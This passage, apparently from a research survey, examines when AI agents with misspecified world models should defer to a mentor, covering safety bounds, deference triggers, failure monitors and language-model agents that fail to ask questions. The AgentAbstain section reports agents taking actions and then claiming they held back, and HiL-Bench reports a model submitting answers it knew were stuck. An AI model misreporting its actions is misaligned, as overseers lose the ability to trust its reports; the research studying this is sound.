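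In Cohen and Hutter's safety bound, $1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$, the true model's starting weight $w(\mu)$ is in the denominator. With $\beta=0.999999$ and $c_E=1/1000$, the bound is 99.8% if that weight is one half. If the weight is one in a thousand, the bound is 0, and at smaller weights it is negative, so in both cases it gives no guarantee.

The proof needs the true model's weight to stay well above zero. Cohen and Hutter show that one divided by this weight stays the same on average after each observation. Suppose a fair coin's true model has a weight of one half and its only rival predicts heads 60% of the time. One divided by the true model's weight is 2. A head raises this to 2.2 and a tail lowers it to 1.8, so the average is still 2. When the true model isn't among the candidates, even the closest model's weight can approach zero. For example, if the only candidates for the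 same coin give heads a 25% and a 75% chance, each model's weight repeatedly falls arbitrarily close to zero.

The safety result is easier to save than the others, at least when the class is finite. Suppose the agent has 1,000 models, each with a twin like the one in Cohen and Hutter's proof, which predicts zero reward forever once some event has happened. If all 2,000 start with equal weight, a model and its twin stay level until the event happens. The most probable of the 2,000 always has a weight of at least 1/2,000, and so does its twin. With $\beta$ above 0.9995, the agent's set must therefore always contain a twin, and the agent won't be the first to cause the event, even if all 2,000 models are false. (At least one of them has to consider the agent's observations possible, or Bayes' rule breaks down.)

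The results about performance have no similar repair. Misspecification can leave a safe agent useless, because without the true model it might never learn the value of its mentor's policy, or might keep finding that every plan has a worst case of zero and defer forever.

### Errors where no mentor goes, and errors where mentors do

Ebtekar and Cohen write that their agent "cannot act on misspecification in regimes that the mentors would not enter". This claim is well supported for the first step into new territory, because their safety proof never uses the weight of the true environment and so would work even if no program could approximate the real world. The proof does need a universal class of models and an $L$ large enough for the event's description.

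The claim doesn't cover familiar situations that change. Suppose the mentor and the robot have both crossed the wooden bridge in the valley hundreds of times. If the bridge collapses without warning, nothing marks the last crossing as novel beforehand, and "the 7,483rd crossing" has too long a description to trigger a handover unless $L$ is very large. A creak might help, because a short program could detect the first creak as a new event. The mentor could then take over, but would still have to know what the creak means.

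It doesn't cover errors on the mentor's own path either. Suppose a mentor sets the seller's prices at first and charges the high price of 10 in one round out of a hundred, so that both prices have a precedent. The line that best fits the data predicts revenue of about 84 at the high price and 67 at the low one, so when the seller takes over, it charges 10 and earns 20. The seller has acted on a misspecified model in a situation its mentor had already entered. The loss is temporary here because the seller's own rounds at the high price soon change the fit, but a robot might not survive its first few errors.

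An agent with a universal model class would have the right model in its class and would eventually find it. Any version that runs on a real computer has a smaller class, so a missing model is likely to be a problem in practice.

### Could the class include everything?

Defenders of realizability can appeal to the universal class from the first section, which contains every world model that a program can approximate. That class includes the true environment unless physics involves something that no computer could imitate.

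This requires surprisingly little data. If the true model takes 100 bits to write down, it starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, and the budget $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is only 69. But it requires an enormous amount of computation. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and an agent that checked a billion every second would need 40 trillion years. Some of them also run forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for their result and hope that approximations will keep its benefits.

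A limit on running time makes the calculation possible in principle but weakens the defence. A real agent's environment contains the computer the agent runs on, and often other programs as large as the agent. An exact model of all this may need more computation than the agent has, so even an ordinary environment can fall outside the model class.

A large model class isn't enough, either. Esponda and Pouzo recount a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that, with infinitely many parameters, starting beliefs can spread over every kind of distribution and still put no weight on models close enough to the truth in KL divergence. The agent may then fail to learn the truth even with more data.

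### Models that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism is another approach, which *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents as a way to deal with priors that leave out the truth. An ordinary world model gives one probability distribution over everything that could happen, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may give a set of distributions. The hypothesis is correct if the truth is in the set.

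The mathematics of such sets is older. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to the statistician Peter Walley. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a version for finite problems, in which each member of the set also comes with a fixed amount that the agent adds to the expected value under that member.

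*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of hypotheses that make a prediction for only one recommended action in each state. For the delivery robot, one such hypothesis might be that the valley road delivers at least 60% of parcels on time on average, with no prediction about the hill. This can be true whether traffic is random or follows a pattern too complicated for the robot to model. It can also be true if the bridge wears and slows the robot down, but not if the bridge collapses.

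*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the idea to slot machines. Each arm has an unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary picks the actual distribution from that set. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but has to learn which one is right. The paper measures the agent's loss against the best value it could guarantee against the adversary. If the robot's hypothesis about the valley is right, its loss is measured against 0.6 a day, even if the road's real average is 0.7. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be right, but the value the agent can guarantee under it is lower.

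This approach still assumes realizability, but in a weaker form that requires only that one of the partial hypotheses be true. Computation is also still difficult. Efficient algorithms exist for a related problem, smoothed online learning, if they have access to a powerful optimiser, but the learner in that problem knows the credal set from the start. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that a robust bandit learner has to learn the credal set.

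Partial hypotheses also don't make up for missing data. If the robot's hypothesis doesn't specify what happens on the hill, the worst-case reward there is zero, so the robot stays in the valley, as any other pessimistic agent would.

### Why no test can find some errors

An agent might instead keep its ordinary models and watch for signs that all of them are wrong, though there is a hard limit on how well this can work.

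Let a test be any rule that looks at the agent's record $h$ and raises an alarm with probability $A(h)$. It may use the agent's weights, the disagreement between its models or anything else that the agent can compute from its record. In environment $\mu$, the probability of an alarm is

$$P_\mu(\text{alarm})=\sum_h A(h)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;\mu(o_t r_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The environment affects this sum only through the results of actions the agent takes with positive probability. If two environments give the same results for all of those actions, every term in the sum is the same, and so is the probability of an alarm.

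A robot that always drives through the valley observes the same things whether the bridge on the hill is sound or weak. If a test based on those observations gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the bridge is sound, it also raises the alarm only 5% of the time when the bridge is weak. Among 1,000 such robots, 100 of which have a weak bridge nearby, we would expect 45 alarms near sound bridges and 5 near weak ones. One alarm in ten is right, but one robot in ten has a weak bridge anyway, so the alarm carries no information about the bridge. A more sensitive test would raise both numbers in the same proportion.

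Rare exploration loosens the limit only slightly. If the robot takes the hill road at random on one morning in a thousand, it has a 31% chance of going there at least once in a year. The test can distinguish the two worlds only if that happens, so with false alarms kept to 5%, it can detect at most 36% of weak bridges in a year. If the bridge is weak and the robot is carrying a full load that morning, it discovers the weakness by falling in.

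The overconfident worker is in the same position. At an effort of 0.618, a world with ability 1 and return 1 gives the same average output as a world with ability 2 and return 0.618. If the random variation is also the same, nothing the worker observes at that effort can reveal its mistake. At an effort of 1, average output would be 2 in the first world and 1.85 in the second, but the worker has no reason to return to that level. Its early results contain some evidence against its model, if it kept them.

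An agent can still know that it lacks data. The robot can count two trips over the hill and conclude that it knows little about the road, which would be correct in both worlds. Pessimism relies on this kind of self-knowledge. The robot can use it to identify where it might be wrong, but not to determine whether it is wrong there.

### What a test can catch

Tests work better on errors that affect the agent's own results. The simplest test is a *predictive check*, which compares what happened with what the model predicted. An agent that is certain of 60% heads expects about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of about 15. A fair coin will give about 500, which is more than six standard deviations too few. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares the 0.6 model only with models that fit worse.

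The seller could also notice its mistake. In equilibrium, its line predicts average sales of 6.7 at the high price, but the true average is 2. If sales typically vary by about 1, a single round at that price is enough to cast doubt on the line.

A *likelihood ratio* makes the comparison more systematic. The agent finds the model in its own class that makes the data most probable, does the same in a richer class, and divides the second probability by the first. If the richer class contains every possible bias of a coin and the 1,000 flips include exactly 500 heads, the fair coin makes them about 700 million times more probable than the 0.6 model does. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 20.4, or 0.0204 per flip, which is the divergence in the coin table above. If the agent's best model had been true, the logarithm would have averaged about one half, however long the record.

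The choice of the richer class determines what the test can detect. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails passes the test above if the agent's own class includes the fair coin, because no fixed bias fits better. To detect the alternation, the agent would need a richer class that includes patterns over time. But a class with no restrictions is useless for continuous measurements such as travel times, because a distribution that allows only the recorded values always fits infinitely better than any smooth one.

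Drift is a common problem that an average can hide. Suppose valley trips take 20 minutes at first, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and wear on the bridge makes each trip 0.005 minutes longer than the last. Over 400 trips the average is about 21 minutes, so a model with a constant average of 21 seems to fit. If the robot compares the first 200 trips with the last 200, it finds a difference of about 1 minute, which is five times the standard error. It can then stop trusting the model before the bridge gives way, as long as the wear affects travel times.

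A mentor's choices can provide evidence about roads the robot never takes. Suppose the robot's model assigns a value of 0.9 to the hill road and 0.7 to the valley road, but the mentor takes the valley road. If mentors choose the better road 95% of the time, this choice favours "the valley is better" over "the hill is better" by 19 to 1. Three independent choices of the valley road would favour it by almost 7,000 to 1, but a mentor's choices are rarely independent because people have habits.

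This doesn't contradict the limit on tests, because a mentor who knows about the bridge acts differently in the two worlds, so the robot's record differs too. If the mentor would take the valley in both worlds, its choice doesn't help the robot tell them apart. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't use such evidence at all, because seeing the mentor avoid the hill changes only the agent's models of the mentor, not its beliefs about the hill.

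### Caution that depends on past predictions

An agent that detects a poor fit still has to decide what to do about it. In some economic models, it switches to another class of models and then trusts that one completely. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has it become more cautious instead. His agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, but evaluates each action $a$ by

$$V_\lambda(a)=\sum_q w(q)\,\min_p\Big[\mathbb{E}_p[u(a,y)]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\Big]$$

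For each model $q$, the agent imagines that the outcomes $y$, with payoff $u$, really follow some less favourable distribution $p$. The penalty for departing from $q$ shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the agent averages over its models. When $\lambda$ is very high, it considers the worst outcome that its models allow.

$\lambda$ now depends on the record. It equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio against a richer class, divided by $c\,t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $c$ is a constant that sets the agent's tolerance.

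In Lanzani's first example, an agent can bet on heads or tails in a coin flip, or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out earns 0. The coin comes up heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. Since 40% is closer to the truth, an ordinary Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails. It expects to win 0.2 per round on average but loses 0.2.

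For the cautious agent, $\lambda$ approaches $0.081/c$, where 0.081 is the divergence of the 40% model from the truth. The table shows the long-run value the agent gives to a bet on tails.

| Tolerance $c$ | Long-run $\lambda$ | Value of betting on tails | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | bet on tails |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | stay out |

With $c$ below 0.2, the agent stays out and avoids the loss. It never discovers that betting on heads would win 0.2 per round, because its extra caution doesn't give it a better model.

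Lanzani proves two results about this rule. With a small enough $c$, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could guarantee itself against any outcome. And if its best model is nearly right, it does hardly any worse than a correctly specified agent might do in a self-confirming equilibrium. The right value of $c$ depends on the decision problem, so a designer can't choose one value for every problem.

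How strongly $\lambda$ responds to a poor fit determines where the agent can settle. If $\lambda$ responds too weakly, the agent attributes its models' failures to chance and can settle only on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern that its models were wrong. If $\lambda$ responds too strongly, for instance because the agent divides by $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$, small failures add up until the agent chooses by the worst outcome its models allow. Lanzani's rule leads to something in between, and he shows that no rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding has both good properties in every problem.

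The agent may never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models leave out the fact that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy, the models predict well, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are wrong and tries the aggressive policy. The predictions then fail, its concern rises, and it returns to the conservative policy. A deferring agent built on the same rule might swing between trusting itself and handing over control.

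More caution doesn't always reduce the harm from a false model. In one of Lanzani's examples, a firm produces too much because it ignores its own effect on the price. Caution helps here, because the firm can reduce its exposure to a price it can't explain by producing less. In another example, a buyer bids too low because it doesn't realise that higher bids attract better goods. When this buyer notices that its model fits badly, it becomes more cautious and finds a bid of zero, which carries no risk, even more attractive.

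Lanzani's agent also optimizes only for the current round, and its actions never change what later actions will do. A weak bridge breaks this assumption, and it also shows a more basic problem with basing caution on past predictions. The agent uses a single $\lambda$ for all actions, set by how well its models explain the data it has. In the valley, the delivery robot's models predict almost perfectly, so $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the robot averages over its models. The hill road then has a value of 0.79 against the valley's 0.7, so the robot drives onto the bridge, even though its accurate predictions in the valley gave it no information about the bridge.

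## Which signals trigger deference in practice, and do they fire in time?

Engineers use simpler triggers than the theoretical ones that Cohen, Hutter and Ebtekar describe. A robot can measure how unfamiliar its situation is, or how unsure it is about its next action, and call its mentor when that number passes a threshold.

A trigger can fail in three ways. It can not fire at all, so the robot drives a full load onto the weak bridge without asking. It can fire when nothing is wrong, for instance because of a new billboard beside the valley road. Or it can fire too late, when the robot is already on the bridge and the planks are cracking.

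A lower threshold makes the robot ask for help more often, so it misses fewer real needs but makes more unnecessary requests. Suppose the robot needs help on 20 of 1,000 trips. With a low threshold it asks on 118 trips, including 18 of the 20. Its *recall*, the share of needs that it catches, is 90%, but its *precision*, the share of its requests that were necessary, is only 15%. With a high threshold it asks on 15 trips, 10 of them necessary, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 67%. Neither measure accounts for lateness, because a call from the middle of the bridge counts as a success in both.

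### What the signals measure

*Ensemble disagreement* is the signal that MOReL uses in simulation, and it can also decide who controls a real robot. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several imitators on the same expert and let them act only if

$$\sigma^2(s)\le\chi\quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\bar a(s)-a_{\text{expert}}(s)\rVert^2\le\tau$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of the imitators' proposed actions and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The variance is 0.5 if four imitators propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, and 50 if they propose −10, 0, 0 and 10. The condition on $\tau$ compares the average with the expert's action, so the expert has to keep paying attention. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor, describes the expert as providing an action at every step.

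Menda and colleagues assume that experts rarely go near danger, which would make unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. The same assumption supports signals that measure distance from the training data. A common method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre.

*Low confidence* is easier to measure, because most policies already give each action a probability. The agent asks for help when its most probable action still has a low probability, or when the probabilities are spread evenly. However, an even spread may only mean that two actions are equally good, such as taking either lane of the same street. *Conformal prediction* turns confidence into a list of plausible actions, and the agent asks for help unless the list contains exactly one.

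*Predicted risk* estimates how likely the agent is to fail from its current state. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a Q-function whose only reward is for reaching the goal, and defines risk as one minus its value. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is sure to finish in 10 steps has a risk of about 0.10, and one that will never finish has a risk of 1.

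In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After 30 demonstrations, the robot practised for 10,000 steps. It called a person whenever its estimate of novelty (the disagreement within an ensemble) or risk was in the top 1% of the values it had recorded.

| What triggered help | Successes afterwards, without help | Successes afterwards, with help available |
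|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| The person's own judgement | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

A novelty test doesn't flag moments that are familiar but difficult, such as when the ring is wedged against the cylinder. The risk estimate covers these, but Hoque and colleagues trust it only near its training data, so their robot asks for help in a novel state whatever the estimated risk. For example, a delivery robot that had never seen a bridge collapse could easily estimate a low risk for the hill.

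The 1% rule also fixes how often the robot asks for help, so a robot that no longer needed any would keep asking at about the same rate until someone changed the budget.

### The agent that asked at the wall

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs from left to right and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on this version learns to reach the end, and usually ignores the coin when it is in the middle of the level.

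In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. On each of 1,000 new levels, the first agent could ask the mentor to choose its next action. The researchers tried five confidence signals and set the thresholds for asking from values recorded in training.

All five did better than no help, but most requests came in the wrong place. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

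Deep SVDD barely beat the confidence signals when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It clearly beat them when applied to the agent's internal features, the numbers that its network computes from the image. But an agent that asked for help at random also did much better than the confidence signals, and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests also come early in a level, before the agent has made a mistake.

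To find out how good a trigger could be, the researchers trained two directly on the changed levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. The trigger given the image fired on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given only the agent's internal features fired on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to fire near ledges, where coins often were. Both did far better than every other method, so triggers better than those based on the ordinary signals were possible.

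The agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. In training, the end of the level was enough to predict the reward, so the agent didn't need to learn about the coin separately. A trigger that reads only those features can't respond to a coin in the wrong place, whatever its threshold. This evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, but the same could happen to a delivery robot whose network never learned to represent the weight of its load.

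### No signal wins everywhere

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, using a benchmark called YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". Its 19 environments are grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. A novice masters one set of tasks and then faces a changed set, where it can hand control to an expert. Each step of expert control carries a penalty, set as a percentage of the expert's average reward per step. If that average is 0.5 and the percentage is 40%, the penalty is 0.2 per step. The score averages over penalties from low to high.

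Setting a threshold is difficult here because the developer has seen neither the changed tasks nor the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation by training a deliberately weaker novice on a few of the original tasks and using the real novice as its expert. They then keep the threshold that works best in this simulation. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments.

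None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments, though, and asking for help at random with a tuned probability again did well. Confidence signals beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study. An engineer therefore can't assume that a signal with a good reputation will work in a new setting.

Choosing thresholds with access to the true test conditions barely helped in most environments, so the rehearsal was good enough. Replacing the triggers with a neural network trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, so comparing a single number with a threshold seems to be too simple a rule. In 15 environments, the network did better when it saw the raw observation and not just the novice's internal features or action probabilities, as the CoinRun result would suggest.

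### Why the members of an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Write the prediction of network $i$ as

$$f_i = f^* + b + d_i$$

where $f^*$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that all the networks share, and $d_i$ is the network's own error. The gap between two networks is $f_i - f_j = d_i - d_j$. The shared error has cancelled out, so no measure of disagreement can contain it.

Suppose every trip over the hill in the log carried a half load. Four networks trained on that log can't learn from it how load affects trip time, and for a full load they predict 24, 25, 25 and 26 minutes. Their predictions differ by at most 2 minutes, even though the trip will end in the river. Averaging more networks barely helps, because it doesn't remove the error they share. If the shared error is typically 3 minutes and each network's own error is typically 1 minute, the average of four networks is typically off by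 3.04 minutes and the average of a hundred by 3.00.

How much this matters depends on how large $b$ is in practice. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) measured how well several signals track the true error of a learned world model. The test data came from simulated robots. Some was collected by policies other than those behind the training data, and some by policies that had exploited the model, so that their return in the model was far above their real return. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the signal orders the errors perfectly and 0 means it is unrelated to them.

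| Signal | Running robot, other policies | Running robot, exploiting policies | Hopping robot, other policies | Hopping robot, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These are useful signals, but on the running robot they weaken for the policies that an alarm most needs to catch.

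Lu and colleagues also treated the signals as alarms for unusually large errors. For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25. Roughly one alarm in four was right, compared with one in a hundred for random alarms. That is impressive for a penalty, which can often be wrong without doing much harm, but a mentor who is called four times for each real problem may stop answering.

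The signals were worse at detecting distance from the training data than at detecting errors, and ensembles were sometimes very certain about inputs far from that data. Lu and colleagues connect this to *feature collapse*, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal features. Some of this certainty is justified, because a model can generalise correctly, but agreement among ensemble members doesn't show whether it has.

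Approximating an ensemble with one model takes less compute than training several, but the members probably share more errors. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) slightly alters the weights of one large robot model and measures how much the altered copies disagree. This requires no extra training, but every copy inherits the original's errors. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble by giving one language model 20 different prompts. In some scenarios, none of the 20 prompts led the model to choose the right option.

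### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction. A language model generates four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds a fifth choice, "none of these". The model then assigns each choice a confidence score, and the robot keeps those above a cut-off.

Engineers set the cut-off from past cases in which they know the right choice. Suppose they have 400 cases and the target is 85%. They rank the cases by the model's confidence in the right choice, from highest to lowest, and use the 341st value as the cut-off. If that value is 0.20, the robot keeps every choice with a confidence of at least 0.20. It acts if only one choice is left, and otherwise asks a person.

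A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the extended ranking, so the right choice has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of passing the cut-off. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off in case the 400 scenarios are unrepresentative. This reasoning holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model leads to more questions: in one comparison, GPT-3.5 triggered requests for help in 86% of scenarios and a better model in 67%.

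The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same source as the 400 scenarios. If the valley was open in all 400, a morning with a landslide isn't equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even if landslides do occur in the data, the 85% is an average over all mornings. If 5% of mornings have landslides, the robot could fail on every one of them and still meet its target.

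The robot's own actions can also break the assumption, because they change what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case, scored by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. On a real arm that sorted toy food, the method had a success rate of 76%, just above its 75% target, compared with 41% without help. But the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks.

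In tests with a kitchen robot, at least two fifths of KnowNo's requests for help were unnecessary. The robot's plan was right in 87% of scenarios with help and 62% without, so it needed help in at most about 38% of them, but it asked in 67%.

Newer detectors for robots are often calibrated only on successful runs, as in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). This limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a model that filters out harmless anomalies, such as a changed background. This should reduce false alarms, but the filter may also discard real failures.

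### Alarms that come with the failure

Several of these robot detectors also have a timing problem. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that a failing robot can look confident for most of a run, with a brief spike of uncertainty only as the failure begins. Averaging over the run hides the spike. If uncertainty is 0.1 for 195 steps and 2.0 for five, the average is about 0.15, the same as for a run with mild uncertainty throughout. The paper instead takes the highest value over a short moving window. This makes the spike visible, but the spike still comes only as the failure begins, and successful runs can have harmless spikes too.

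Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for erratic changes in a robot's planned actions and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is still making progress. The paper states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them. That is soon enough when the robot can recover, for example by picking up a cup it dropped, but too late when the failure can't be undone, such as when a weak bridge collapses under the robot.

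### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

An agent built on a language model can ask a person in plain words, and many products include a tool for this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use it. Each of the 300 programming and database tasks was missing three to five necessary facts, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about a missing fact. The table shows results for the database tasks, counting success as at least one correct answer in three attempts.

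| Model | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

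The same researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant ones, which also improved its results. Training on either database tasks or programming helped with the other.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's performance suffers when it receives missing information late. They removed a piece of information from the agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. They reported the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

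| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In a separate set of office tasks, three models decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value, if the office tasks resemble those in the table. Some late answers still help. In code repair, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

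Asking every question at the start wouldn't solve this. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its HiL-Bench questions before exploring the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps become visible only after work begins.

Deferring too late is worst when the action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one task and stop or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. When the agents should have stopped, they went ahead without objecting about 20% of the time. In another 2.6% of cases, they took the action and then stated that they had held back. In a typical late failure, an agent cancels a flight before checking whether it can book another. The models were no better at stopping when the action would change something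 (58.5%) than when the task was only to report information (61.8%).

Newer models still rarely ask users questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that call for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

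### What brings an agent to the edge of its data

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent a reason to ask by moving the coin, changing the tasks or deleting a requirement. The agent then encountered the change while acting as usual. The results show how well a trigger responds to such changes, but not how often a cautious agent's own choices would set it off.

Deference signals probably seldom fire in time for a pessimistic agent. A novelty signal fires when the agent is about to leave its data, but pessimistic training teaches the agent to stay inside them. The delivery robot's networks agree about the valley every morning, so a trigger that checks the current situation doesn't fire once in ten thousand mornings. This is correct, because the robot can drive safely there, but it also means the robot never asks about the hill.

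The robot could instead check the roads it considers and rejects. Its networks' predictions about the hill differ, so this trigger would fire every morning. The mentor would get 365 calls a year about the hill, even though the robot was going to take the valley anyway.

Using one signal for both caution and deference can also prevent deference when it is needed. Suppose 100 possible actions are dangerous and ensemble disagreement flags 90 of them. On a random sample of dangerous actions, the trigger has a recall of 90%. But if the robot's pessimism already rules out every flagged action, the only dangerous actions it can still choose are the other 10, and the trigger catches none of them. Lu and colleagues found weaker correlations for exploiting policies on the running robot, which may be a mild form of this problem. However, those policies had searched for high predicted reward without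 any penalty, and the hopping robot showed no clear drop.

Agents sometimes end up in situations their data doesn't cover by accident, as imitators do when their small mistakes add up. The ring-threading robot sometimes called for help with trouble it had caused itself. An agent that is still learning, or that sometimes acts at random, will also stray. But once a cautious agent performs reliably, its trigger fires mostly because the world has changed.

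Whether the trigger fires in time depends on what the agent can see before it acts. A robot whose features represent blocked roads can see a landslide across the valley road from a distance and call its mentor before it turns towards the hill. But if the depot starts loading heavier parcels and the robot has no sensor for weight, none of the signals in this section will change.

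## Who can gather the missing evidence, and at what risk?

The delivery robot could learn whether the bridge holds by making a fully loaded trip over the hill, but a robot willing to make every such trip will eventually be destroyed on one.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a version of this for *asymptotically optimal* agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In any environment that a computer program could produce, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from the agent's current situation. This is a weak requirement, because even an agent in a trap meets it if nothing else it could do there would be better.

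An asymptotically optimal agent must nevertheless keep trying everything. Suppose a robot drives onto thin ice five times and then stops for good. Imagine a second world that matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth drive. The robot's record is the same in both worlds, so it would stop in the second world too and miss that reward. An asymptotically optimal agent can't do this, so it has to keep driving onto the ice. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't already offer nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses a similar imaginary world that gives zero reward forever instead.

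If each drive has at least a 1% chance of sinking the robot, its chance of surviving 500 drives is below 1%. In general, any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, for example locked in a room where it can't harm itself.

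An agent can avoid this by no longer exploring, but then its errors remain. In another example from the paper, one action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. At the start, a Bayesian agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ finds the second action worth trying. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, it puts the chance that the action will ever pay at about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so it never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step 101, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

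One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test this, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor by handing over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching.

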